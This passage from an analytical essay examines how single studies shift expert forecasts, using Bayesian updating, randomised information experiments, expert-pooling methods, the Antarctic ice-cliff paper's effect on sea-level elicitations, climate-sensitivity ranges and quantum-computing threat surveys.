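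A Bayesian's possible revisions should average out to zero, and hers do: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, her current estimate. If she had said 50% instead of 30%, the average would be 14%, so at least one of her numbers would be wrong. In that case, she might have been exaggerating how impressed she would be.

Before a paper is published, researchers can ask an expert what her estimate would be if it reported a particular result. Once the result is out, they can ask for her estimate again. If she said she would go to 30% and went only to 15%, she may have been slow to update, or the paper may have been less convincing than she had imagined. The earlier question could include only the headline finding, but the paper also has a method, a sample and possibly some obvious flaws.

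An expert asked to suppose that a laboratory has reported some striking AI capability by 2027 may also imagine faster progress everywhere else. Her conditional forecast then includes the other evidence she would expect to see in that world, so it overstates how much the report alone would change her estimate. The same problem can arise with the conditional questions that researchers have asked forecasters about AI and biological risks.

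The method also requires someone to know which results are coming. That is feasible for a scheduled trial or a planned benchmark, but no one will have made conditional forecasts for a paper that surprises the whole field.

### Showing a study to people at random

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the study. The answers of those who don't see it are the best available estimate of how the others would have answered without it, because the two groups initially differ only by chance. Several such experiments have tested people who use research in their work, though none of those described here concerned ice sheets or the future of AI.

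Hjort and colleagues recruited 764 officials from 579 Brazilian municipalities, almost half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. The average answer was 0.42 standard deviations, about twice the gain from an extra year of high school in Brazil. The researchers then offered each official the result of one of four trials, picked at random. Officials bid for it with lottery tickets, but the price was usually zero, so 80 to 90% received the result whatever they had bid. Afterwards, they gave a new estimate.

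| Trial shown | Participants in the trial | Average estimate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 130 | 0.51 | +0.10 |
| Michigan | 123 | 0.49 | +0.08 |
| Colombia | 1,420 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| United States | 4,667 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

The researchers didn't ask for a second estimate from officials who saw no study. To treat the changes in the last column as effects of the trials, we have to assume that nobody's opinion would have changed in those few minutes anyway, which seems reasonable. The gap of 0.16 between the officials shown the Jamaican and US trials doesn't depend on that assumption, because the trial offered on the tablet was chosen at random.

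On average, the officials put about two-thirds of the weight on their earlier estimate and one-third on the trial, so someone who had expected 0.4 and saw a result of 0.7 would move to about 0.5. However, 28% of officials didn't change their estimate, 15% moved away from the trial's result and 13% moved past it. Some of this variation arose because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1. The officials also gave a second trial 30% less weight than the first, so the order in which experts read two papers could affect how influential each appears.

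This experiment measured beliefs within minutes. To look for lasting effects, Hjort and colleagues ran another with the mayors of 1,818 municipalities. They invited 881 of them at random to a 45-minute session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders 15 to 24 months later, and the researchers estimate that attending the session raised that likelihood by 10 percentage points. Beliefs about the letters' effectiveness had also shifted. Some of the effect on policy may have come from reminding mayors that such letters exist.

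Researchers can't stop experts from reading a published paper, but they could invite a randomly chosen group to read it. The analyst would then have to compare everyone who was invited with everyone who wasn't. Experts who accept are likely to be keener than the rest, so comparing only them with the control group would bring back the problem of people choosing what they read.

The Brazilian officials gave only a best guess, so neither experiment shows how research changes the tails of a forecast. Vivalt and Coville collected whole distributions from 400 policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers, recruited mostly at workshops and at the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. In the main test, participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw the results of two hypothetical studies, and then assigned the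 probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomised whether the results included one that was better or worse than the participant expected, and how wide the confidence intervals were.

Participants gave good news more weight than bad news. The difference was 17 percentage points in one sample, but only 8 points, and not statistically significant, among people whose answers fell between their earlier estimate and the new result. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias and didn't find it, so it may not be general. Vivalt and Coville also found signs that participants paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. They simulated how a typical participant with both biases would respond to six new studies. The participant's 95% range would be 2.2 percentage points wide, compared with 3.2 for a Bayesian. Their central estimates would differ much less, at 4.5 and 4.1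 points respectively. If the simulation is right, reading more research could lead people to assign too little probability to extreme outcomes even when their best guesses are reasonable. The researchers in the sample were not significantly less biased than the policymakers.

These results came from hypothetical studies, but a separate part of the survey used real ones. In that part, participants divided a small sum of real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw larger estimated effects of cash transfers gave 7 percentage points more of the money to cash transfers.

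Random assignment leaves little doubt that the paper caused the difference, but the setting is artificial. Participants know that researchers are watching how they use the information and may feel some pressure to respond to it. Outside an experiment, an expert hears colleagues criticise a paper for months before anyone asks her for an estimate. Influential papers are also the hardest to test, because soon after publication every expert may have heard of them. Researchers would have to reach experts before publication, with the cooperation of the paper's authors.

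Sample size is also a constraint. With the same 20-point spread as before, an experiment needs about 98 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, so a panel of 13 or 22 ice-sheet experts is far too small.

### How pooling can create or hide a shift

All of these methods end with someone summarising the answers, and how they do it can determine whether there is a shift to explain. Suppose ten experts are forecasting sea-level rise in centimetres, and each starts with a bell curve that has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15, so they all give a rise above 100 almost no chance. Then a paper persuades one of them to switch to a curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 40, which raises her probability of a rise above 100 to 60%.

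With equal weights, the averaged distribution puts a 6% probability on values above 100. That is more than 5%, so the group's 95th percentile is now above 100, even though nine of the ten experts haven't changed their estimates.

| How the analyst calculates the group's 95th percentile | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The median expert's 95th percentile | 55 | 55 |
| The average of the ten 95th percentiles | 55 | 67 |
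| The averaged distribution, equal weights | 55 | 110 |
| The averaged distribution, 4% weight on the persuaded expert | 55 | 62 |
| The averaged distribution, 30% weight on the persuaded expert | 55 | 149 |

One could accurately report either that the paper doubled the group's upper estimate or that it left the typical expert's estimate unchanged. Pooling estimates can also hide changes. If a second paper persuades one expert and pushes another, who started with the same view, in the opposite direction, the averaged distribution can stay the same even though both experts changed their minds.

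Climate researchers have argued about this choice using real experts' answers. From their 2012 elicitation, Bamber and Aspinall calculated a 95th percentile of 84 centimetres for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level between 2010 and 2100. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalysed the same answers and got 53 centimetres. They gave every expert equal weight, modelled the spread of opinion about each percentile separately, and reported the middle of the results. They objected that a few experts with both very high estimates and high weights had strongly influenced the original figures for Antarctica.

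De Vries and van de Wal found that the pooled 2012 upper limit for West Antarctica, 16.9 millimetres a year, lay far out in the right tail of the individual answers. We therefore can't tell from the reported rise in the pooled limit between 2010 and 2012 how many of the 13 experts had become more worried.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that the alternative method amounts to averaging percentiles, which suppresses high estimates that only some experts hold. It is equivalent to taking a harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities, which stays close to the smallest of them. For example, the ordinary average of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is about 0.02. If one expert considers a range of values very unlikely, the pooled distribution will also give that range a low probability, almost regardless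 of what the others think.

They also tested the method on expert panels that had answered questions with known answers. In 18 of 33 panels, the averaged percentiles fitted the truth so badly that a standard test would reject them. That is a good reason not to average percentiles, though a method that does well on test questions could still be wrong about the year 2100. Averaging percentiles also makes it hard to see when a paper has changed only one expert's estimate.

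Another criticism by de Vries and van de Wal seems stronger to me. An analyst has to fit a curve to get from three percentiles to a total for the century. The original study used a log-normal curve, which has a long right tail and a lowest possible value that nobody had asked the experts about. When de Vries and van de Wal fitted the curve exactly to the three percentiles, the estimate rose from 84 centimetres to 117. With a different lowest value, it was 70. Bamber and colleagues replied that their software hadn't required them to choose a lowest value, but accepted that other curves were possible.

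The estimates drawn from a single range can also depend on how the range is interpreted. In *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses*, Fuller, Wong and Keller (2017) started with a range of 12.8 to 61.9 centimetres for Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100, taken from an earlier study that included no guidance on how to interpret it. They tried a uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely, a beta distribution that leans towards the lower end, and a normal distribution with the ends of the range two standard deviations from the mean. After they combined each with a simple ice-sheet model, the 95th percentile was 59 centimetres for the uniform distribution, 48 for the beta and 55 for the normal. Before this step, the uniform and beta distributions ruled out anything above 61.9 centimetres,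 while the normal distribution left about a 2% chance.

An analyst who used the beta distribution for one wave and the uniform distribution for the next could therefore report an 11-centimetre rise in the upper estimate even if no expert had changed their answers. Publishing the individual answers lets anyone process both waves the same way and see how many experts changed their estimates.

### Rival explanations to check

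- New respondents: does the shift remain among people who answered both times?
- Altered wording: did both waves use the same definition, answer format, fitted curve and pooling method?
- Simultaneous events: what else came out between the two sets of answers, and did estimates also move on questions that the paper doesn't address?
- Drop-outs: did the people who left give different answers in the first wave from those who stayed?
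- Time passing towards a fixed date: how much of the change would have happened anyway? Someone who gives an event a 20% chance within 20 years, with the same risk each year, should give it only about 15% five years later if it hasn't happened.

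## Did one Antarctic study raise experts' upper estimates of sea-level rise?

In 2016, DeConto and Pollard published *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*. In their computer model, Antarctica alone raised sea level by up to about a metre by 2100 if greenhouse-gas emissions stayed high. Two years later, a panel of ice-sheet experts gave an upper estimate of 178 centimetres for all the ice sheets in a very warm world, more than double the 84 centimetres from the 2012 elicitation.

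It is unclear how much of the increase in experts' upper estimates the paper caused. Differences between the two exercises could account for about half of the increase, and perhaps all of it. Upper projections of sea-level rise had also been increasing for years before the paper came out.

### The same experts in 2010 and 2012

The best-controlled repeat survey of experts predates the Antarctic study. Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 experts in 2010, and 14 took part. In 2012, the same experts, minus one, answered the 11 main questions again, with the same wording and without looking up their earlier answers.

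The main result was the total rate at which the ice sheets would be raising sea level in 2100, and the two rounds' pooled estimates of it had a correlation of 0.988. Some experts said their views had changed, but the middle of the pooled distribution stayed the same and its upper tail lengthened only slightly. The much larger increase described earlier, from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year, was in the upper limit for West Antarctica alone.

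The upper limit for one ice sheet can rise sharply without raising the total much, because an extreme total usually requires high values from several ice sheets at once. Fitting a curve to the answers may also have removed some of the increase. In the distribution that Bamber and Aspinall fitted to the 2012 answers, West Antarctica had a 5% chance of exceeding 11 millimetres a year, well below the pooled upper limit of 16.9.

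Bamber and Aspinall don't name any publication as the cause of the rise in experts' upper limit for West Antarctica. DeConto and Pollard's mechanism probably didn't cause it, since the first projections to include that mechanism appeared in 2015 and 2016. The limit could therefore rise by 60% in two years without DeConto and Pollard's paper, so a rise after 2016 isn't strong evidence that the paper influenced experts.

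Another question in the same survey shows how much the weighting of experts can matter. Bamber and Aspinall asked how likely it was that the ice loss seen by satellites was part of a long-term trend rather than natural variability. The group's average was about 60% in both years when experts were weighted equally, but it rose from 34% to 50% when they were weighted by their performance on the test questions. The 2018 results also depend on performance weights.

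### How collapsing ice cliffs could raise sea level

The mechanism in the 2016 paper begins with ice shelves, the floating edges of an ice sheet, which hold back the ice on land behind them. In a warmer climate, meltwater fills crevasses in a shelf and forces them deeper, a process called hydrofracture. If the shelf breaks up quickly, it leaves a cliff at the edge of the grounded ice. If the cliff is tall enough, the stress on it exceeds the strength of the ice, and it collapses.

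In much of West Antarctica, the bed slopes downwards inland, so each collapse could expose a taller cliff that fails in turn. This process is called marine ice cliff instability. In 2013, Bamber and Aspinall had in mind a different process, marine ice-sheet instability, in which the ice retreats down the same slope even if no cliffs collapse.

*The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule DeConto and Pollard used for how fast the cliffs would retreat. Under this rule, cliffs began to fail at 80 metres above sea level, and those taller than 100 metres retreated at up to 10 metres a day, or nearly 4 kilometres a year. The rule came from limited observations of two glaciers, one in Greenland and one on the Antarctic Peninsula, and nobody has directly observed the runaway process.

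The result depended heavily on how the researchers tuned the model to the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* gives Antarctica's average contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 as 64 centimetres when the model had to match a Pliocene sea-level rise of 5 to 15 metres, and 105 centimetres when the target was 10 to 20 metres. The widely quoted figure of about a metre is the average of the second set of simulations, whose one-standard-deviation range extended to 135 centimetres.

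Both averages were far above what most specialists had published. In three earlier studies from the same comparison, the 95th percentile for Antarctica was between 13 and 33 centimetres. In a 2008 study, Pfeffer and colleagues looked for the most extreme physically plausible response and set an upper bound of 62 centimetres for Antarctica (cited in Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022, *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*).

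An expert who found the 2016 paper even moderately convincing therefore had good reason to raise her upper estimate, but also to be careful, because the result came from a single model with a simple rule for cliff collapse. She might already have raised her estimate, because Pollard, DeConto and Alley had published an earlier version of the model with collapsing cliffs in 2015.

### Comparing the 2012 and 2018 panels

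In early 2018, researchers held two workshops, with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* reports a 95th percentile of 178 centimetres from the ice sheets if warming reaches 5 °C by 2100, and 81 centimetres if it reaches 2 °C. After adding glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater, the researchers got a 95th percentile above 2 metres for the warmer scenario. They concluded that experts had become more uncertain since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) Fifth Assessment Report in 2013, particularly about how the ice would flow.

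The two exercises differed in almost every respect that could affect an upper estimate.

| | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 13 | 22, of whom 20 remained in the analysis |
| Warming by 2100 | The experts' own expectation, about 3.5 °C | Fixed at 2 °C or 5 °C |
| Test questions | 4 | 16 |
| Links between ice sheets | Correlations chosen by the researchers | Estimated by each expert, including links between extremes |
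| Shape of the distributions | Log-normal curves | Flat steps between each expert's percentiles |
| 95th percentile | 84 cm | 81 cm or 178 cm |

The difference in warming is the easiest to adjust for. The earlier experts expected about 3.5 °C of warming, halfway between the two later scenarios. The midpoint of the later estimates, 81 and 178 centimetres, is about 130, so for similar warming the increase from the earlier estimate of 84 would be about 46 centimetres instead of 94. This adjustment is rough because ice loss may not increase steadily with temperature.

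Some of the remaining difference comes from how the studies treated links between processes. If warm conditions melt Greenland's surface and also speed up West Antarctica's glaciers, very high contributions from the two will tend to coincide, giving the total a longer upper tail. Including the experts' views on these links raised the 2018 estimates by roughly 15%. Removing that increase would lower the figure of 130 to about 113, but this adjustment is probably too large because Bamber and Aspinall had also assumed some correlation.

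The 2012 figure is also uncertain. De Vries and van de Wal got 117 centimetres instead of 84 when they fitted the same type of curve exactly to the experts' percentiles. Comparing 113 with 117 would show no rise. Nobody knows which combination of adjustments is right, but the choice affects the apparent change at least as much as anything the experts may have read.

### A closer comparison

The supplement to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* allows a better comparison. In it, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues describe a pilot with nine of the 2012 experts, which covered the same processes as the later workshops in a world 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The supplement also includes results that treat those processes as independent, which removes the difference in how the researchers handled links between them. The table compares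 the pilot with the 2018 results, interpolated to 3 °C.

| 95th percentile by 2100 | Pilot | 2018, interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 112 cm | 111 cm |
| Performance weights | 72 cm | 86 cm |

When experts are weighted equally, the upper estimate barely differs between the pilot and 2018. When they are weighted by their performance on test questions, it is 14 centimetres higher in 2018, but this method gave weight to only two experts in each exercise, so the difference could simply reflect who scored best. In both exercises, the two methods' upper estimates differ by more than either one changed between the pilot and 2018.

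The pilot has no stated date, which seriously weakens the comparison. The briefing note describing it is from September 2017, but one of the researchers, Roger Cooke, gave a talk on the subject in 2013. If the nine experts answered before the 2016 paper, their answers suggest that the typical upper estimate at 3 °C hardly moved. If they answered afterwards, the pilot can't be used to measure the paper's effect. It is also possible that the paper raised estimates only for much warmer worlds, where ice shelves are more likely to break up.

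The published figure of 178 centimetres is also based on fewer experts' answers than the size of the panel suggests. Bamber and colleagues removed two experts who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. Of the remaining 20, only eight did well enough on the test questions to receive any weight, so the other 12 experts' answers didn't affect the figure. Two of the eight had 58% of the weight between them, and a change of mind by either could have shifted the group's estimate noticeably.

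DeConto was on the Washington panel, which complicates any claim about his paper's influence, because a high estimate from him wouldn't show that the paper had persuaded anyone else. The supplement identifies answers only by number, so readers can't tell how much weight his had. Hélène Seroussi, who attended the Washington workshop, and Hilmar Gudmundsson, who attended the one near London, both later co-wrote the 2024 study that challenged the cliff mechanism.

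### Did Greenland's upper estimate rise too?

One way to test whether a paper shifted experts' estimates is to look at their estimates for a question it has no bearing on. Greenland's ice loss is close to such a question, because Greenland has few ice shelves and little of its ice rests below sea level near the coast. A study of Antarctic ice cliffs therefore gives experts little reason to expect more melting there.

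In 2012, experts gave Greenland the narrowest 90% range of the three ice sheets and West Antarctica the longest upper tail. By 2018, their upper estimates for Greenland were higher than those for West Antarctica. With 2 °C of warming, the 95th percentile was 51 centimetres for Greenland and 42 for West Antarctica. With 5 °C, the figures were 93 and 91. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2012 ranges were for annual rates and the later ones for totals. But it suggests that something other than Antarctic cliffs was widening the experts' ranges, either new evidence about Greenland or a different set of experts.

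In the 5 °C scenario, the experts' 90% range for Greenland's meltwater spanned 74 centimetres, not far short of the 91 centimetres for ice flowing out of West Antarctica. In their 2022 analysis, Bamber and colleagues said they had expected specialists to be more confident about surface melting, which is fairly well understood as a process. The experts saw changes in the reflectivity of Greenland's surface as the main influence on its balance of snowfall and melting, and reflectivity depends on things that climate models represent poorly, such as cloud cover, summer rain and algae growing on the ice.

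The experts also ranked six processes that could affect how fast the ice flows into the sea. For both West and East Antarctica, they ranked support from ice shelves first in every century up to 2300. They expected cliff failure to become more important later in West Antarctica, so the rankings aren't evidence that it dominated their estimates for 2100. However, not every expert completed this part, and the categories overlap. Cliffs can collapse only after a shelf has gone, so an expert worried about cliffs could reasonably have ranked ice shelves first.

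In the questionnaire, experts said which processes mattered, but they weren't asked why their upper estimates were higher than they would have been a few years earlier. Even if they had ranked cliff failure first, that wouldn't have shown whether the 2016 paper, the 2015 paper or their own research had raised their estimates.

### Signs that the paper did have an effect

Some of the evidence fits the idea that the paper influenced the experts. In DeConto and Pollard's simulations, East Antarctica also lost a significant amount of ice by 2100 under high emissions. The experts' median for East Antarctica was close to zero in both 2018 scenarios, but the 95th percentile rose from 12 centimetres with 2 °C of warming to 46 with 5 °C. One would expect this pattern if the experts gave a small probability to a mechanism that only strong warming could set off. However, marine ice-sheet instability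 could produce the same pattern, because parts of East Antarctica also rest on bedrock below sea level.

Bamber and colleagues compared the experts' Antarctic estimate with projections from a 2019 study by Edwards and colleagues, who used an emulator, a fast statistical substitute for an ice-sheet model, to project ice loss with and without cliff instability. The experts' range was higher than the projections without cliff instability, but their median and 95th percentile were well below those of the projections that included it. This could mean that the experts took the mechanism seriously without accepting the 2016 figures, or that they were worried about other kinds of instability.

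A paper this prominent probably had some effect on the upper estimates for a very warm world, especially as the 2018 study lists cliff instability among the processes researchers had added to models since 2013. But no measurement separates the paper's effect from other influences, and the comparison at 3 °C gives little reason to think the effect was large under moderate warming.

### Upper projections had already risen

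*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) presents a database of 74 studies published from 1983 onwards that projected global sea level. Most used models and only two surveyed experts, so the database records what scientists published rather than what they privately believed. It can still show whether high figures appeared before 2016.

The central estimates in the database were fairly consistent over time, but the upper estimates changed. In the 1980s, studies that gave a range put its upper end at 1.3–1.8 metres. By 2007, this had narrowed to 0.6–0.9 metres, and from 2013 to 2018 it widened to 0.5–2.5 metres.

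The range narrowed partly because modellers left out some of the ice loss. The IPCC's 2007 report gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres, lower than in 2001, mainly because it didn't count faster ice flow from Greenland's glaciers and West Antarctica. The IPCC warned that this flow could add a great deal to sea-level rise. Garner and colleagues suggest that the narrowing and later widening may be an example of negative learning.

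Some of the widening may also come from the growing number of studies. Garner and colleagues found no new global projections between the IPCC reports of 2001 and 2007, and their narrowest upper range, 0.57 to 0.86 metres, matches the figures in the 2001 report alone. From 2013 to 2018, 28 studies came out. The highest and lowest of 28 studies will usually be further apart than the scenarios in one report, even if no one has become more worried.

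But high estimates were common well before DeConto and Pollard's paper. Under high emissions, Rahmstorf and colleagues had a 95th percentile of 2.03 metres in 2012, Jevrejeva and colleagues had 1.80 metres in 2014, and Grinsted and colleagues had 1.83 metres in 2015. From 2007 onwards, many researchers projected sea level from its past relationship with temperature, because they were dissatisfied with physical models and satellites had shown ice loss. This method often gave higher results than physical models, and it did not involve ice cliffs.

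The database includes one direct measurement of how much the 2016 paper could change a projection. In 2017, Bakker and colleagues projected sea-level rise under high emissions twice, once with their own estimate for Antarctica and once with DeConto and Pollard's. Using DeConto and Pollard's estimate raised the 95th percentile from 1.59 to 2.37 metres. The average rose by about as much, from 1.16 to 1.95 metres, because in the second projection they treated the cliff mechanism as real instead of giving it a small probability.

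The highest projection published since 2013, equivalent to 2.54 metres over a century, also used DeConto and Pollard's figures. A few single estimates from the 1980s and 1990s were higher, at around 3 metres, but the highest from the temperature-based models of 2007 to 2013 was 2.05 metres. DeConto and Pollard's paper therefore seems to have raised the top of the recent range by up to half a metre. These increases came from putting a new number into a calculation, so they don't show that Bakker or anyone else thought the number was right.

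### Have the upper estimates come back down?

In 2021, DeConto, Pollard and a larger team sharply lowered the 2016 estimate, using new simulations with updated climate data and calibration. Under the same high-emissions scenario, the Antarctic contribution by 2100 was about 35 centimetres instead of up to a metre. The new 95th percentile was 60 centimetres, below the average of 105 in the higher set of 2016 simulations and almost identical to Pfeffer and colleagues' upper bound from 2008. An expert who had followed the latest extreme figure for Antarctica would have raised their upper estimate by more than 40 centimetres and then lowered it by about the same amount.

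Morlighem and colleagues tested the mechanism itself by replacing the original rule with one from more detailed simulations of ice fracture, in which cliffs can stand up to 135 metres above sea level. Cliffs at that height retreat by only about a metre a day, but the rate rises steeply with height and can exceed the old maximum of 10 metres a day.

They put this rule into three ice-sheet models and removed all the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, which earlier research had identified as especially vulnerable. In each simulation, the ice front stayed close to its starting position for the next 100 years. Only a few stretches of cliff were tall enough to fail. Without the floating ice, the glacier also flowed up to 3 kilometres a year faster, which replaced the ice that broke off. It thinned by at least 100 metres a year near the front, which lowered the cliffs.

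To test the taller cliffs that might be exposed further inland, the researchers also forced the glacier to retreat for 50 years into a deeper basin before removing the shelf. This exposed long stretches of cliff above the threshold. The front retreated slightly for a couple of years and then stopped, for the same reasons as before. In further tests, the cliffs had to crumble 25 times faster before the retreat became unstoppable.

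Several of the study's assumptions made a collapse more likely than it would be in reality. For example, the shelf vanished instantly, and fallen ice never piled up to support the cliff. But all three models used the same rule for cliff failure, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about the rule. The scientists who devised the rule considered it conservative because they thought real cliffs would probably fail at lower heights and retreat faster. The simulations also left out more ordinary ways that icebergs break off. A 25-fold margin makes a modest error in the speed less worrying, but it doesn't show that the threshold is right.

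The study should lower an expert's upper estimate, but by how much depends on what the estimate was based on. The invented expert from earlier gave a mechanism a 10% chance and had a 95th percentile of 100 centimetres. If she thinks the new result was half as likely if the mechanism is real as if it isn't, her probability falls to about 5% and her 95th percentile to about 68 centimetres. A reassuring study can therefore undo most of the effect of an alarming one. But an expert who was mainly worried about marine ice-sheet instability would have less reason to change her estimate, because Morlighem and colleagues say their results don't rule it out.

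The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report kept the extreme case but separated it from its main projections. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports both sets of figures. The main projection for fairly high emissions, which included only processes that scientists could model with medium confidence, was a rise of 0.68 metres by 2100, with a likely range of 0.55 to 0.90. The "low-likelihood, high-impact" case assumed higher emissions and included less well understood processes. Its 83rd percentile was 1.61 metres, including 0.56 from Antarctica.

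This arrangement addresses Garner and colleagues' criticism that the likely ranges in earlier reports gave no information about the highest 17% of outcomes. It also lets planners consider a disputed mechanism without that mechanism affecting the main range. Morlighem and colleagues call the high rates in that case speculative and want researchers to re-evaluate projections that include cliff instability.

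Planners had reasons to keep high scenarios even before the cliff paper. The highest scenario that Parris and colleagues compiled in 2012 was 2 metres by 2100, according to Garner and colleagues' database. Sweet and colleagues added an extreme scenario of 2.5 metres in 2017. After the 2018 elicitation, the researchers who ran it also recommended planning for the possibility of more than 2 metres, based on the experts' answers rather than any single model. Withdrawing the 2016 figure therefore wouldn't automatically remove the case for a 2-metre scenario.

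The experts answered in 2018, before both the 2021 revision and the 2024 study, so their answers can't show whether their upper estimates have since fallen. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* still uses those answers to show how links between processes affect the chance of extreme sea levels. The best test would be to ask the same 22 people the same questions again, and this time to ask which studies had changed their minds.

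## Do other climate and technology forecasts react in the same way?

The ice-cliff paper described a new way for the sea to rise quickly. Many influential papers only replace an old number with a better one, while others make a claim that laboratories can check within weeks. Forecasts of climate sensitivity, quantum computing, wind-energy costs and a supposed superconductor show how estimates change after these other kinds of papers.

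### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979, a panel of US scientists led by Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC repeated that range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and lowered it back to 1.5 °C in 2013, but the upper end stayed at 4.5 °C throughout.

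Knutti and Hegerl (2008) complained of "disturbingly little progress" in narrowing the range. They thought that observations favoured a value of about 3 °C and set a firm lower limit, but that the physics of the climate's response made higher values hard to rule out. A simple formula shows the difficulty:

*S = 1.2 °C / (1 − f)*

Here *S* is the climate sensitivity, 1.2 °C is roughly the warming from doubled carbon dioxide if nothing else changed, and *f* is the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and water vapour. The warming is 2.4 °C if *f* is 0.5, 3 °C if it is 0.6, 4 °C at 0.7 and 6 °C at 0.8. Each equal increase in *f* adds more warming than the last, so an expert who is equally unsure about feedbacks in both directions will have a long upper tail in their estimate of *S*.

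A modest finding about clouds could therefore move an upper estimate a lot. If it persuaded an expert to lower her highest plausible *f* from 0.8 to 0.75, her upper estimate would fall from 6 to 4.8 °C. Raising her lowest plausible value from 0.4 to 0.45 would lift her lower estimate only from 2 to about 2.2 °C. The physics explains why the upper end was so uncertain, but not why scientists kept choosing the same figure for it.

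In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues proposed a social explanation for why the range stayed the same. They described it as an "anchor" in a sense closer to a ship's anchor, a fixed point that kept the policy debate from drifting, than to the psychologists' "anchoring", people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they see. Modellers changed the evidence behind the range several times, and nobody had said precisely what probability it covered, so the numbers could stay the same as new results came in. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, describes their study as an analysis of a particularly stable "boundary object", something that different groups can share even though each understands it in its own way.

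If they were right, the official range could stay the same while individual scientists changed their minds. Interviews are a better way to find out what those scientists thought. For a study published in 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists. Most centred their estimates of climate sensitivity around 2 to 3 °C, and one put it close to zero. Morgan and Keith also worked on *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues, 2010), which was based on interviews with 14 leading climate scientists. Ten of them gave more than a 17% chance to a sensitivity above 4.5 °C.

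A "likely" range in the IPCC's sense leaves up to about a 17% chance of a higher value, assuming the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends. Most of the interviewed experts therefore gave values above the official range more probability than it implied. CCSP (2008), a draft report by the US Climate Change Science Program, suggests that such gaps arise partly because interviews capture the full spread of opinion, while social pressure in a group can limit discussion of extreme views.

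We can't tell from the two elicitations whether any paper changed the probability experts gave to extreme outcomes, because the elicitations were 15 years apart and didn't track the same group of experts. Most experts in the later study thought another 20 years of research would reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

The upper end finally fell after a 2020 assessment by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, who included Knutti and Hegerl. They combined evidence from studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Their main result was a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. A year later, the IPCC narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. It also gave a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C, whereas its previous report had allowed up to a 10% chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C.

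Combining evidence can shrink a tail even if no single study is decisive. Suppose an expert gives values above 4.5 °C a 17% chance, and each of three independent lines of evidence is half as likely if the true value is that high as if it is lower. Her odds fall from 17:83 to 17:664, or about 2.5%. If two of the three lines share the same weakness and should count as one, her probability falls only to about 5%. Much of the argument about such an assessment is therefore about how independent the evidence is.

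The Sherwood assessment probably helped lower the IPCC's upper estimate, though the IPCC also reviewed the evidence itself and several scientists worked on both. Piers Forster, for example, co-wrote the assessment and was one of the two leaders of the IPCC chapter. As with DeConto's seat on the ice-sheet panel, this overlap makes it hard to say who persuaded whom. The assessment also reviewed decades of research, so its influence is weak evidence of how experts react to a single new result.

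### Quantum computing

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption system that depends on how hard it is to factor a 2,048-bit number. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking it would take about 20 million physical qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025, Gidney cut the estimate to under one million.

The Global Risk Institute has published a survey of quantum experts every year since 2019. According to *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), the main question has never changed. Experts estimate how likely it is that, within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a machine that can factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. They choose from seven answers, ranging from "extremely unlikely" (below 1%) to "extremely likely" (above 99%).

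Each answer covers a range, so Mosca and Piani calculate one average from the bottom of every range and another from the top. In 2024, the lower average for the chance of such a machine within 10 years was 19%, and the upper was 34%. In the first wave after Gidney's paper, they were 28% and 49%, according to *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The upper average had risen by only 3 points between 2023 and 2024, so a 15-point rise looks like a strong reaction to something.

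A review by the consultant Ivezic (2026), which has the same title as the 2025 report, gives enough detail to compare how many experts chose each answer.

| Chance within 10 years | Experts in 2024 | Experts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 15 | 7 |
| 5% to 30% | 7 | 6 |
| About 50% | 5 | 7 |
| Above 70% | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 32 | 26 |

The number of confident experts hardly changed. The main difference is that eight fewer people gave a chance below 5%, but the survey had six fewer people overall. Ivezic also makes the increase look larger than it was by putting the lower figure for 2024 at 14%, when the experts' answers in the 2024 report average 19%.

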